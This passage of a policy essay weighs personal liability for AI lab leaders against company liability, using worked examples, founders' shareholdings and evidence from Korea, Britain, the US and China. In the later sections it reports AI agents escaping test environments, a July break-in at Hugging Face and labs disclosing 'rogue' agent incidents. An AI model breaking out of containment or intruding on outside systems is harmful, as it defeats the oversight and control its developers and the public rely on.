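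### When company liability is enough

A company that must pay for all the harm its staff cause has good reason to discipline them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, add that the company can also make misconduct harder to commit, look for it and report it. The company's liability makes its threats to staff credible. Without that liability, staff might expect the company to drop an expensive investigation once the harm was done.

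This depends on the company being able to pay for the harm and to discipline the people who cause it. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example of how discipline can fail. An accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4 percent if a worker takes no care and 1 percent if he does, and taking care costs him the equivalent of $2,000. Care is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $15,000 of harm. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold his pay of about $32,000. Taking care lowers his chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to him, so he takes no care. If the state can also fine him $100,000, he has about $133,000 at stake. Taking care is then worth about $4,000 to him, so he does.

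The company gains from the fine too. Its wage and liability costs per worker fall from $50,000 to $38,000, even though it has to pay each worker more for running the risk of a fine. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's liability by the amount of the fine, so that the combined payments of company and worker equal the harm. They see no point in charging the company more than the harm, since it already wants its staff to be careful. The exception is misconduct that often escapes detection. If courts catch one case in ten, the company should pay ten times the harm.

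They would also hold the company and the employee to different standards. The company would pay whenever its activities caused harm, but the state would punish an employee only for negligence. An employee who took enough care would then face no penalty, which gives him a strong reason to take that care, and the state could threaten prison without imprisoning many people. This supports the reasonable-steps test in British banking over the strictest reading of *Park*. The argument is weaker if courts often make mistakes, because an employee who fears a wrongful conviction may avoid worthwhile work.

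In this example the company wants more care than the worker does, but at an AI lab the chief executive and the shareholders may both want speed. The law professor Reinier Kraakman notes in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) that company liability may do little to deter top managers who act for their own benefit, particularly if the firm is likely to go bankrupt anyway. The leaders of a lab that was running out of money and falling behind its rivals would have little to lose from a fine on the company.

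### An executive with 2 percent of a lab

In this invented example, a founder runs a lab worth $500 billion and owns 2 percent of it, so his shares are worth $10 billion. His safety staff ask him to delay a model, which would cut the lab's value by 10 percent and cost him $1 billion. If he goes ahead, there is a 10 percent chance that a court will fine the lab $1 billion. His share of the fine would be $20 million, so his expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $2 million. The delay would cost him 500 times as much.

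The fine is too small to influence the leader or the other shareholders. Together they would lose $50 billion from the delay and can expect to lose $100 million from the fine, and each of them faces the same ratio. His interests match theirs, so this case doesn't show that the law must threaten him personally. If $1 billion were all the harm the model could do, the delay might not be worth its cost.

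If a lab has a 10 percent chance of being fined, the fine would have to be $500 billion, the lab's entire value, to outweigh the cost of the delay. If the authorities caught half of such cases, a $100 billion fine would be enough.

Suppose a hired chief executive with no shares faces the same decision at a similar lab and would lose a $2 million bonus by delaying. Each man also earns a salary of $5 million a year. The table shows each man's expected loss from various sanctions, if each sanction has a 10 percent chance of being imposed.

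| Sanction | Founder, who loses $1 billion by delaying | Hired chief executive, who loses $2 million by delaying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion fine on the company | $2 million | Nothing |
| $1 million fine on him | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ten-year ban from the industry | $5 million in salary | $5 million in salary |
| Loss of unvested shares (a fifth of the founder's stake) | $200 million | Nothing |
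| A year in prison | Enough if he would give up $1 billion to avoid a 10 percent chance of it | Enough if he would give up $2 million to avoid a 10 percent chance of it |

If only money matters, the ban deters the hired chief executive but not the founder. The company fine costs the hired executive nothing unless the board cuts his pay or dismisses him. The founder would have to risk losing all $10 billion of his shares before the threat matched the cost of delay.

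But money is probably a poor measure of what a billionaire cares about. A man with $9 billion lives much as he would with $10 billion, so a fine may hardly affect him. A ban would stop him from running his company, and running it may be the main reason he still works. A year in prison would be about as unpleasant for him as for anyone else. Both are probably much stronger threats to a founder than the table suggests, though only evidence about real executives can settle that. By the same reasoning, the $1 billion cost of delay matters less to him, and he may be in a hurry mainly because he wants to beat his rivals.

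Much of the $50 billion would go to rivals that did not wait. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, as saying he held back on AI for years until he decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not". If the leaders of every lab faced the same penalty, rivals would be more likely to wait too, and waiting would cost less. If the delay cut the lab's value by only 2 percent, the founder would lose $200 million, the same amount he could expect to lose from the threat to his unvested shares.

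A personal threat can also make leaders too cautious. The hired chief executive would accept the delay to avoid a $5 million expected loss, even if the model was safe and the delay cost everyone else $50 billion. Kraakman cites Bruce Chapman's argument that making the firm pay instead of its managers protects it from managers who would be too cautious in order to protect themselves. This is another reason to require negligence before banning anyone.

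### What lab leaders own

Polinsky and Shavell argued for public penalties largely because employees have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. In 1993 they thought even a chief executive was unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at a very large company. Anthropic's founders are far richer than that. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that each held about 240 million shares before the company went public in November. The Portuguese version, *Fundadores da Anthropic já têm fortuna de US$ 14 bi cada*, puts the seven founders' combined stake at about 10 percent, or roughly 1.4 percent each. The Next Web's earlier report, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent.

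Each founder was worth about $24 billion after the listing, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders*. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost Amodei about $2.4 billion. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which would cost him about $14,000 through his shares.

Deferring Amodei's bonus, as Australia does with bankers, would make little difference either. He earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*. Losing all of that pay would reduce his fortune by less than a thousandth. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company filing cited by Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly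 $80 billion*. Even if they keep the pledge, they may mind losing money meant for charity as much as losing their own.

Other leaders' stakes vary widely. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta, so a $1 billion fine on the company would cost him about $130 million. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. His lack of equity made him more like the hired chief executive on paper, but he was already very rich from other investments, and the board had tried and failed to remove him.

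Anthropic has a stronger formal check on its leader. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company elects and can remove most of its directors, so the trustees could install a board willing to dismiss Amodei. However, the founders' joint company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Early employees also made fortunes from the listing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, so many of them would lose money if a dispute over safety delayed a release.

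### Who pays a leader's penalty

A personal penalty deters a leader much less if somebody else pays it. Kraakman writes that well-funded companies "invariably" shield their managers through insurance or by indemnifying them, which means paying their legal costs, settlements or fines. He sees managers' liability for ordinary civil wrongs mainly as a fallback for victims when the company can't pay.

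Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, gives executives a good deal of protection. For example, it allows exculpation, where a company's charter excuses directors from damages for carelessness. Delaware first allowed this in 1986, a year after its Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for selling the company too hastily. In 2022 the state extended exculpation to senior officers, though they can still owe damages in suits brought on the company's behalf. Exculpation applies only to claims by the company and its shareholders, so it would not protect an executive from a suit by Hugging Face or from prosecution.

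When someone outside the company sues or prosecutes an executive, section 145 of Delaware's corporation law lets the company pay his legal costs, damages, settlements and even criminal fines if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was not harming the company's interests. In a criminal case he must also have had no reasonable cause to think his conduct was unlawful, but a conviction does not by itself show that he failed these tests. This would weaken an AI law modelled on *Park*, because an officer convicted of a violation he knew nothing about may well have acted in good faith, and the company could then pay his fine. It would be harder to justify paying for a leader who knew he was breaking the law.

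When shareholders sue an executive on the company's behalf, the company can cover his legal costs but generally not the damages, since it would be paying itself. Directors' and officers' insurance can pay instead, as it did in the Boeing settlement. Delaware law lets companies buy this insurance even for losses they could not reimburse themselves. The policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion typically applies only after a final judgment, so an executive who settles often stays insured.

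Outside directors have rarely paid anything themselves, in the United States or elsewhere, according to *Outside Director Liability*, a paper in the *Journal of Institutional and Theoretical Economics*. One exception came after the energy company Enron collapsed, when ten former directors agreed in 2005 to pay $13 million of their own money. The paper defends this arrangement in countries where directors care enough about their reputations to be vigilant.

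| Sanction | Can somebody else bear it? |
|---|---|
| Legal costs | Yes. The company usually pays them as the case goes along. |
| Damages to outsiders | Usually, through the company or its insurer |
| Fines | Often, if the executive acted in good faith and no law forbids it |
| Loss of unvested shares or bonus | Not directly, but a friendly board can grant new ones |
| Ban from the industry | No, though he keeps the shares he owns |
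| Prison | No |

Legislators can prohibit anyone else from paying a person's fine. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, forbids companies to pay the fines it imposes on their staff. British financial regulators likewise forbid firms to pay their managers' penalties, so TSB was not allowed to pay Carlos Abarca's fine.

A company might get round such a ban by raising an executive's salary in advance. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the threat still works when the company does this, because the worker receives the extra pay whether or not he is careful. A promise to reimburse him afterwards would remove most of his reason to take care. Polinsky and Shavell would still allow indemnification if the company and the employee together pay for the whole harm, because the company then has to weigh the benefit of protecting its staff against the cost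 of more accidents. A frontier developer could easily pay for harm on the scale of the July break-in, so a ban on indemnification may be unnecessary there. The case for a ban is much stronger for disasters that the company could not pay for.

Higher fines are another option. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a second-best penalty for cases where fines are too weak, either because the person has too little wealth or because the law caps the fine. A cap, not a lack of wealth, would limit Amodei's fine. The British regulator used a rate of 15 percent of annual income for Abarca. At that rate, Amodei would owe $2.7 million on his 2025 pay, or $3.6 billion if the fine were based on his wealth. A legislature that wanted to avoid imprisoning lab leaders could base their fines on wealth.

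### Penalties that come after a disaster

Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, but it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. In principle it could just about pay for another Hurricane Katrina, at an estimated $125 billion, but for less than 1 percent of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. It could hardly raise the rest by selling shares, because their price would collapse after it caused such a disaster.

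Suppose that if the illustrative lab releases the model without delay, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice the cost of the delay, so the lab should wait. But the lab can lose at most its own value of $500 billion, so its expected loss is $50 billion, the same as the cost of the delay. If the disaster is half as likely and twice as costly, the expected harm is still $100 billion, but the lab's expected loss falls to $25 billion and it goes ahead. Company liability therefore works worst against the rarest and largest disasters.

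Personal fines would not help much, because a founder's wealth is mostly shares in the same lab, which would be nearly worthless by the time a court could take them. Prison would still be possible unless the disaster had killed the founder or shut down the courts. Friedman reports that Amodei puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. A leader who carries on despite such an estimate, perhaps because he thinks less careful people would otherwise take the lead, is unlikely to stop for fear of prison.

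The penalty therefore has to come earlier, after a breach of a safety rule or a near miss. Suppose a lab runs 20 dangerous tests a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the law bans the leader only after a disaster, his chance of a ban that year is about 2 percent. Now suppose the law requires monitors to run during every test, inspectors check one test in ten at random, and the leader is banned if they find the monitors off. If he leaves them off all year, his chance of a ban is about 88 percent.

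The existing rules and proposals differ in what has to happen before anyone is liable.

| Rule | What must have happened | Could it apply before a disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability in tort | Harm to the person suing | Only after a smaller harm |
| The proposed ARCH Act | A catastrophe above its thresholds | No |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Bad faith by the leader and a loss to the company | Only after a smaller loss |
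| Superior responsibility | A crime by a subordinate | Only if an earlier act was a crime |
| Liability for knowingly allowing an offence | A breach of law that the leader knew about | Yes, if the law forbids the dangerous conduct itself |
| The *Park* doctrine | A breach of a rule by the company | Yes |
| Britain's duty of responsibility | A breach by the firm and a failure by the manager to take reasonable steps | Yes |
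| Ireland's conduct standards | A breach by the executive | Yes, even if the firm broke no rule |

The *Park* doctrine and the senior-manager regimes are therefore better suited to preventing catastrophes than superior responsibility, which was made for atrocities. Liability under them also depends less on luck, since they can apply to a careless leader before any agent escapes. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would also apply before a catastrophe, but the company would pay them.

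Punishing breaches only covers dangers that legislators have thought to forbid. Company liability gives the lab a reason to look for other dangers, at least up to the amount it can pay, so a personal penalty should supplement it rather than replace it. Arlen and Kornhauser go further in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, arguing that company liability is vital to deterring individuals because the law also works by expressing social condemnation.

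If inspectors catch most breaches, the personal penalty for each could be fairly mild. A three-month suspension would cost the hired chief executive $1.25 million in salary, and with an 88 percent chance of being caught, he could expect to lose $1.1 million. That is less than his $2 million bonus, so a six-month suspension would be a safer choice. The founder would barely notice the lost salary, but somebody else would run his lab during those months.

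## What happened where executives were made personally liable

Invented examples can show when the threat of personal liability ought to change an executive's decision, but only real cases can show whether it does. The largest body of evidence comes from South Korea, where chief executives have faced possible prison sentences over workplace deaths since the Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022.

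### Prison for workplace deaths in South Korea

The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021; English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute) applies to whoever represents a business and has general charge of it, or who runs its safety work with comparable authority. That person must provide staff and money for a safety system, take steps to keep an accident from happening again, obey official orders to fix hazards, and manage the business so that it follows safety law. If a worker dies because that person neglected these duties, a court can impose a prison sentence of at least a year or a fine of up to one billion won (about $750,000). The company can be fined up to five billion won unless it supervised that person properly.

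South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act first applied to businesses with at least 50 staff and construction projects worth at least five billion won. Since January 2024 it has also covered smaller businesses, except those with fewer than five staff. Like Britain's duty of responsibility for bankers, it punishes leaders for their own failure to take precautions. But Korean prosecutors can act only after someone has died or several people have been badly hurt.

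South Korean courts send few of the executives they convict over industrial accidents to prison. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* describes a review by the parliament's research service, which found that the authorities had handled 1,252 cases by August 2025 and that 917 were still open. Courts acquitted 10.7 percent of defendants, compared with 3.1 percent in ordinary criminal cases. The suspended sentence rate was 85.7 percent, compared with 36.5 percent in ordinary cases, and the average fine was about $55,000. Of the 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026).

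The heaviest sentence went to Park Soon-kwan, chief executive of Aricell, and was later cut from 15 years in prison to four. In June 2024 lithium batteries exploded at a factory Aricell owned, and 23 workers died in the fire. A district court sentenced Park in September 2025, an appeals court reduced the term in April 2026, and the Supreme Court confirmed the shorter term in October, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). The appeals judges reduced it partly because they would not punish Park for breaking a duty that no rule clearly stated. The safety standards required emergency exits in buildings with hazardous work areas, but did not expressly require them on floors without such an area, according to Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*.

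Executives do not always go to prison after repeated deaths either. In November 2026 a court gave a former chief executive of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel a two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years, as 김 (2026) reports in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*. Five workers had died at one of the company's plants since the act took effect.

Korean judges have refused to let chief executives shift liability to a safety officer. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), a study of 53 judgments up to July 2025, found that courts looked for the person with the final say and had never accepted an independent safety chief in the chief executive's place. In the Aricell case, the Supreme Court likewise held that a company's overall head who keeps the final say remains liable even if there is a safety chief, according to 최 (2026), in *‘23명 참사’ 아리셀 대표 징역 4년 확정… 유족 ‘울분’*.

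That reasoning can also protect somebody above the chief executive. Two days after the act took effect, part of a quarry owned by Sampyo Industries collapsed. Prosecutors charged the chairman, Jeong Do-won, alleging that he had approved a dangerous digging method to produce more stone. A judge acquitted him in February 2026. She found too little physical evidence for the allegation, and the company had a separate chief executive who controlled the safety staff and budget. Prosecutors have appealed.

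### Did fewer workers die?

Industrial accident deaths in South Korea have fallen, but not in a pattern that clearly suggests the act is the cause. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the labour ministry's figures for the first nine months of each year.

| Year | Deaths, January to September | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | The act covers businesses with 50 or more staff |
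| 2023 | 459 | Nothing in the act's coverage |
| 2024 | 443 | The act now covers most businesses with 5 to 49 staff |
| 2025 | 457 | Aricell's chief executive receives 15 years in late September |
| 2026 | 366 | Stricter inspections; the Aricell sentence falls to four years |

This series starts in 2022, so it cannot show what happened before the act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) gives an older one. Fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, when chief executives faced no threat of this kind. The number of deaths fell by about 2.7 percent a year, even though the insured workforce doubled. In the newer series, it fell by about 3.6 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. The two series count deaths differently, so the comparison is rough, but deaths seem to have fallen at a similar rate in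 the act's first three years and in the two decades before it.

The drop of 20 percent in 2026 is too large to be chance. But the act's terms were the same as in 2025, and the ministry attributed the drop to stricter inspections and more safety work by employers. The 15-year sentence may have frightened executives into some of that work. Nobody can tell from these totals how much of the drop came from the sentence and how much from the inspections, because deaths fell by similar proportions at workplaces with fewer than 50 staff (18.9 percent) and at larger ones (21.4 percent), and by then the act covered most of both.

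Deaths fell by 91 in 2026, and about 60 of that decline was in construction, an industry that had been shrinking. Bizhankook reports that construction starts fell by about 24 percent in 2023 and 6 percent in 2024. Analysts think the slump explains some of the earlier decline in deaths, but it probably doesn't explain most of it, since the number of construction workers fell by less than 3 percent over those two years.

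A better test, called difference-in-differences, compares businesses that the act covered with those it did not yet cover. Researchers subtract the change in the uncovered group's death rate from the change in the covered group's, which cancels out anything that affected both equally, such as a recession. Park, Woo and Lee applied this method to national statistics from 2017 to 2023 in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* and found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Rates of occupational disease did fall in construction, but many such diseases take years to develop, and when a study checks several outcomes in several industries, one will sometimes improve by chance.

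The raw numbers for 2023 fit this result. Covered workplaces had 12 fewer deaths than the year before, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun, but most of the national decline came from smaller workplaces. A labour ministry official declined to credit the act.

The study may still understate the act's effect. Small businesses had known since 2021 that it would apply to them from 2024, and if they prepared early, the two groups would look alike even if the law was working. Size is also an imperfect guide to which businesses the act covers. In January 2026 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) rejected a company's argument that it was exempt because the plant where a worker died had fewer than 50 staff. Two years is also a short time in which to judge the law, since most cases under it were still open in its fourth year. Park and colleagues have fairly good evidence against a large, quick effect, but they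 cannot rule out a small or slow one.

Korea's law also posed only a mild threat. The statute set a minimum sentence of one year in prison, but a chief executive who asked his lawyer would have learned that he would almost certainly avoid prison. A law that reliably imprisoned or banned people might have done more.

*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) concludes that harsher liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents. The effect depends on how much control executives have over what workers do. This conclusion is theoretical and is based on game theory, which models how each person's best choice depends on what others do.

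### What British bankers say and what regulators counted

British bankers' opinions of their own regime are much more favourable than the Korean statistics on the act. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed a sample of 140 firms and their senior managers and checked some of the regulator's own records. The survey answers give a rather different impression from the records.

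| Subject | What people said | What the records contained |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms saw meaningful improvement. | Firms reported 16 disciplinary actions against senior managers in about four and a half years. There are about 7,850 senior posts. |
| Pay | Firms said they considered managers' responsibilities when setting pay. | Firms cut pay after nearly 400 risk events from 2014 to 2018, but the data did not confirm that the regime had added to this. |
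| Appointments | The regulator considered its checks an effective screen. | It had never formally rejected a candidate, though firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020. |
| Holding people to account | About 70 percent of the regulator's supervisors said the regime had helped. | The regulator had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016. |

Some of these records are hard to interpret. Sixteen disciplinary reports could mean that senior bankers behave well or that their employers don't report misconduct. The regulator thought the number modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to report it. Some applicants who withdrew might also have failed had they continued.

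A more basic weakness of the survey, which the regulator acknowledged, is that it was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules worked. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the survey included fewer than 10 percent of the firms covered by the rules. The sample's size matters less, because a well-chosen sample can be small and a larger one would not have made the answers more candid.

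In 2016, 58 percent of bank staff surveyed by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019, 66 percent agreed. Staff have less reason than their leaders to flatter the regulator, so this is probably the best sign that something changed. But the survey measures only opinion, and the board surveyed a wider range of staff over time.

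According to Mondaq, UK Finance, the banks' trade association, interviewed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported more caution about risk. Some of the managers complained in UK Finance's *SMCR* that the rules had made people concentrate on recording their decisions. The interviews cannot show whether the caution led banks to make fewer bad loans or only to keep better records.

The regime's start date makes it hard to measure more than this. It began for every bank on the same day in March 2016, so no British banks were left outside it as a comparison group. A researcher would have to compare British banks with foreign ones, but the Brexit referendum soon gave British banks other reasons to be careful.

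In a 2007 survey for Britain's competition authority, companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent to price-fixing and ranked disqualifying directors above fines. Here too, the actual effect is hard to measure because statistics leave out undiscovered cartels. A fall in known cartels could mean that there are fewer cartels or that they hide better.

### Signing the company's accounts

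Financial reporting in the United States is easier to study, because companies publish their accounts every quarter. After the collapse of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully up to 20.

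Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive charged under this provision. His signature vouching for the numbers was not enough to convict him, because prosecutors also had to prove that he knew they were false. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that he knew, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

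Certification may nevertheless have changed how companies prepare their accounts. In a 2008 paper, the accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared companies' behaviour before and after the act. Managers can inflate their reported profits through accounting judgements, such as assuming that more customers will pay their bills. They can also change the business itself, for instance by postponing research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The researchers found that the use of accounting judgements to inflate profits rose steadily until 2002 and then fell, while the use of discounts and cuts rose.

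Finance chiefs had good reason to switch from false estimates to postponing research. They risk prison for certifying a false estimate, whereas postponing a research project is legal and auditors can't easily object to it. But the postponement may do the company more lasting damage than the false estimate would.

It is unclear how much of this came from the signatures. The same act created a new regulator for auditors, required companies to test their internal controls, and applied to nearly all listed American companies at once. The scandals themselves had also made investors suspicious. The study is therefore good evidence that managers changed their methods, but much weaker evidence that they did so because of the threat of prison.

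### When the law took liability away

Governments have also reduced liability, sometimes for one group of companies and not for another. That gives researchers a natural comparison.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a Supreme Court decision on toxic waste, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A parent company normally doesn't have to pay the debts of a subsidiary it owns. Before 1998, federal courts in some parts of the country made parents pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's waste if they were able to control the subsidiary. The Supreme Court limited this to parents that had directly operated the polluting site. The decision gave parents in those regions new protection, while parents elsewhere mostly had it already.

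Akey and Appel studied 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in different regions. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. Their output did not measurably increase, and they made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes.

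The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, where the parent's liability would have mattered most. It was also stronger where the parent's executives had pay that rewarded volatility, such as share options, which gain value from a big success but cannot fall below zero. This study has a much cleaner comparison than any of the Korean or British evidence. But the protection went to the parent companies, and it affected their managers only through their pay and shares.

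In 2001 Nevada largely freed directors and officers from liability for damages unless they had committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of law. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust found in 2014 that companies incorporated there became less valuable and performed worse after the change. Also in 2014, Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct.

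A company chooses where to incorporate, though, and managers who expect trouble may choose Nevada because of its law. Barzuza and Smith stress this explanation. Donelson and Yust partly avoid this problem by following companies before and after 2001, but their results mainly concern losses to shareholders, not harm to outsiders.

The most persuasive study of managers with their own money at risk looks at bankers in nineteenth-century New England, who could lose their personal property if their bank failed. New laws let married women keep their own property, so bankers who married after the change could shelter their wives' wealth from creditors, while those who had married earlier could not. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared banks run by the two groups between 1867 and 1880.

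Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital and broke lending rules more often. They also lost more in the depression that began in 1873. The difference was greatest where the wife had brought a large fortune into the marriage. Hardly anybody chose a wedding date with bank regulation in mind, so the comparison is fairly convincing. It isolates how a manager behaves when he personally has less to lose, which the other studies mix with other effects.

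### Lifetime liability in Chinese state companies

In 2016 China's central government told provinces and cities to hold executives of state-owned companies responsible for life if their major decisions broke the rules. Seventeen provinces and 23 cities had adopted such systems by 2017, and all 31 mainland provinces and 135 cities had by 2021. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2025) uses these different starting dates to compare companies already under the system with companies not yet under it.

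Companies under the system became less likely to commit environmental violations and committed fewer of them. They also had stronger internal controls and invested more in cleaner production. The effect was larger where courts were less efficient and where executives owned fewer shares, so personal accountability seems to have helped most where other pressures were weak.

There are two reasons to treat the study with caution. It counts only the violations that officials recorded, and a local government that owns a company may record fewer once violations can hurt the careers of the company's executives. Beijing was also sending inspection teams around the country to enforce environmental law in the same years. Comparing provinces separates the effect of the inspections from that of the new accountability rules only if the two did not reach provinces at the same time.

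### From factories and banks to AI labs

All of this evidence depends on events that happen often. Even in South Korea, with about 500 deaths in nine months, a fall of 10 percent from one year to the next could easily be chance. Serious incidents at AI labs are far rarer. Suppose there are four a year on average, and a new law cuts this to two. Even if the law had done nothing, about one year in four would have two or fewer. Researchers would need figures for at least six years before the law and six years after it to be reasonably confident that it worked, and by then the models and safety methods would have changed greatly.

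The size of any effect therefore won't carry over to AI labs, so nobody can use the 5 to 9 percent from American chemical plants to predict how many fewer AI agents would escape.

The behaviour behind the figure probably carries over to AI labs. When liability fell, companies spent less on precautions and did not change their output. A lab has similar costs that bring in no revenue, such as computing power for monitors and engineers to watch the tests, and its leaders can cut them without delaying a model. Executives whose pay rewarded volatility were the most likely to cut precautions, and lab leaders who own shares have a great deal to gain from being first. The finding supports heavy liability for the company at least as much as it supports personal liability.

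The New England banks are the best evidence that a personal stake matters as well, but the stake there was most of a family's property, and few fines would take that large a share of a lab founder's wealth. The Chinese study also suggests that accountability would work less well on a founder than on a hired chief executive, because it had more effect where executives owned little of the company. Otherwise the study is a poor guide to American labs, because the state that punished these executives also employed them.

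Managers' switch from accounting tricks to cutting research should be a warning for any new field. If a law made AI lab leaders liable for releasing unsafe models, they might release fewer and use more of them inside the company, where the July break-in began. Korea may be another example. Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Restricts Corporate ESG Investment* describes a study linking the act to lower long-term spending on environmental and social goals, possibly because companies faced higher compliance costs. A lab under pressure to document its test enclosures might likewise spend less on research into why agents try to escape.

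The Korean death figures are a weaker argument against personal liability for lab leaders than they first appear. The head of a Korean building company may have hundreds of sites and never visit most of them, while a lab's chief executive can stop any test with one message. An inspector could also watch a handful of labs far more closely than the Korean ministry can watch the country's employers. But builders know how to keep people from falling off a roof, while labs still lack a reliable way to contain agents. Park and Hahn's point about control applies here, because a leader who cannot control his agents can do less in response to the threat of liability.

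Korean courts' treatment of the act applies more directly to AI labs. Judges held whoever had the final say responsible, which would make it hard for a lab's chief executive to shift responsibility to a head of safety. They also reduced a sentence in a case over 23 deaths because a rule about exits was vague. American judges apply the same principle to criminal statutes, so a containment rule for AI agents would need precise wording.

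British bankers' enthusiasm suggests that naming people in advance is workable and that most of them get used to it, but it is weak evidence about whether AI agents would escape less often.

A legislature could get better evidence by measuring precautions instead of disasters. A large lab may run thousands of tests a year, so a regulator could record how many ran with their monitors off, how long staff took to answer an alert, and how often somebody approved a restart without knowing what had caused the problem. A change in precautions would show up in these figures within months. But the labs would supply the figures, and a leader who could lose his job over them would have a reason to want them to look good.

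## Whether personal liability brings problems to light or buries them

A leader who wants his lab's safety figures to look good has a reason to find out early what is going wrong, and advocates of personal liability such as Tsetis count on this. Critics expect people threatened with liability to write less down, hide incidents and blame somebody junior.

Both can be right, because liability can help bad news get from the engineer to the chief executive but keep it from victims, regulators and other labs with the same weakness. A chief executive who could go to prison may insist on hearing about every escape within the hour, and then tell nobody outside the company except his lawyer. If the head of security is also liable, even the chief executive may not find out.

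### What the labs chose to tell

Outsiders know about much of the agents' misconduct only because a lab told them. After the July break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had missed. Slabe recounts that a misunderstanding had left the test environments unsealed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six cases in September, the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Four more cases in October brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of those four "critical", but it had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI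 discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The law probably required little of this. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require even the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. The published cases are also a small fraction of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them unknown to the public.

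A leader facing a ban or prison would probably have made some of these disclosures anyway, because someone else had already made them or was about to.

| Disclosure | Could outsiders have found out by themselves? | Would a threatened leader still have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in | Probably. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion. | Probably |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Perhaps, but nobody is known to have done so. | Doubtful, since he could have skipped the review |
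| OpenAI's published cases | Some of them | Perhaps only those that others might expose |
| OpenAI's agent records, which it opened to outside researchers | No | Probably not, unless a law required it |

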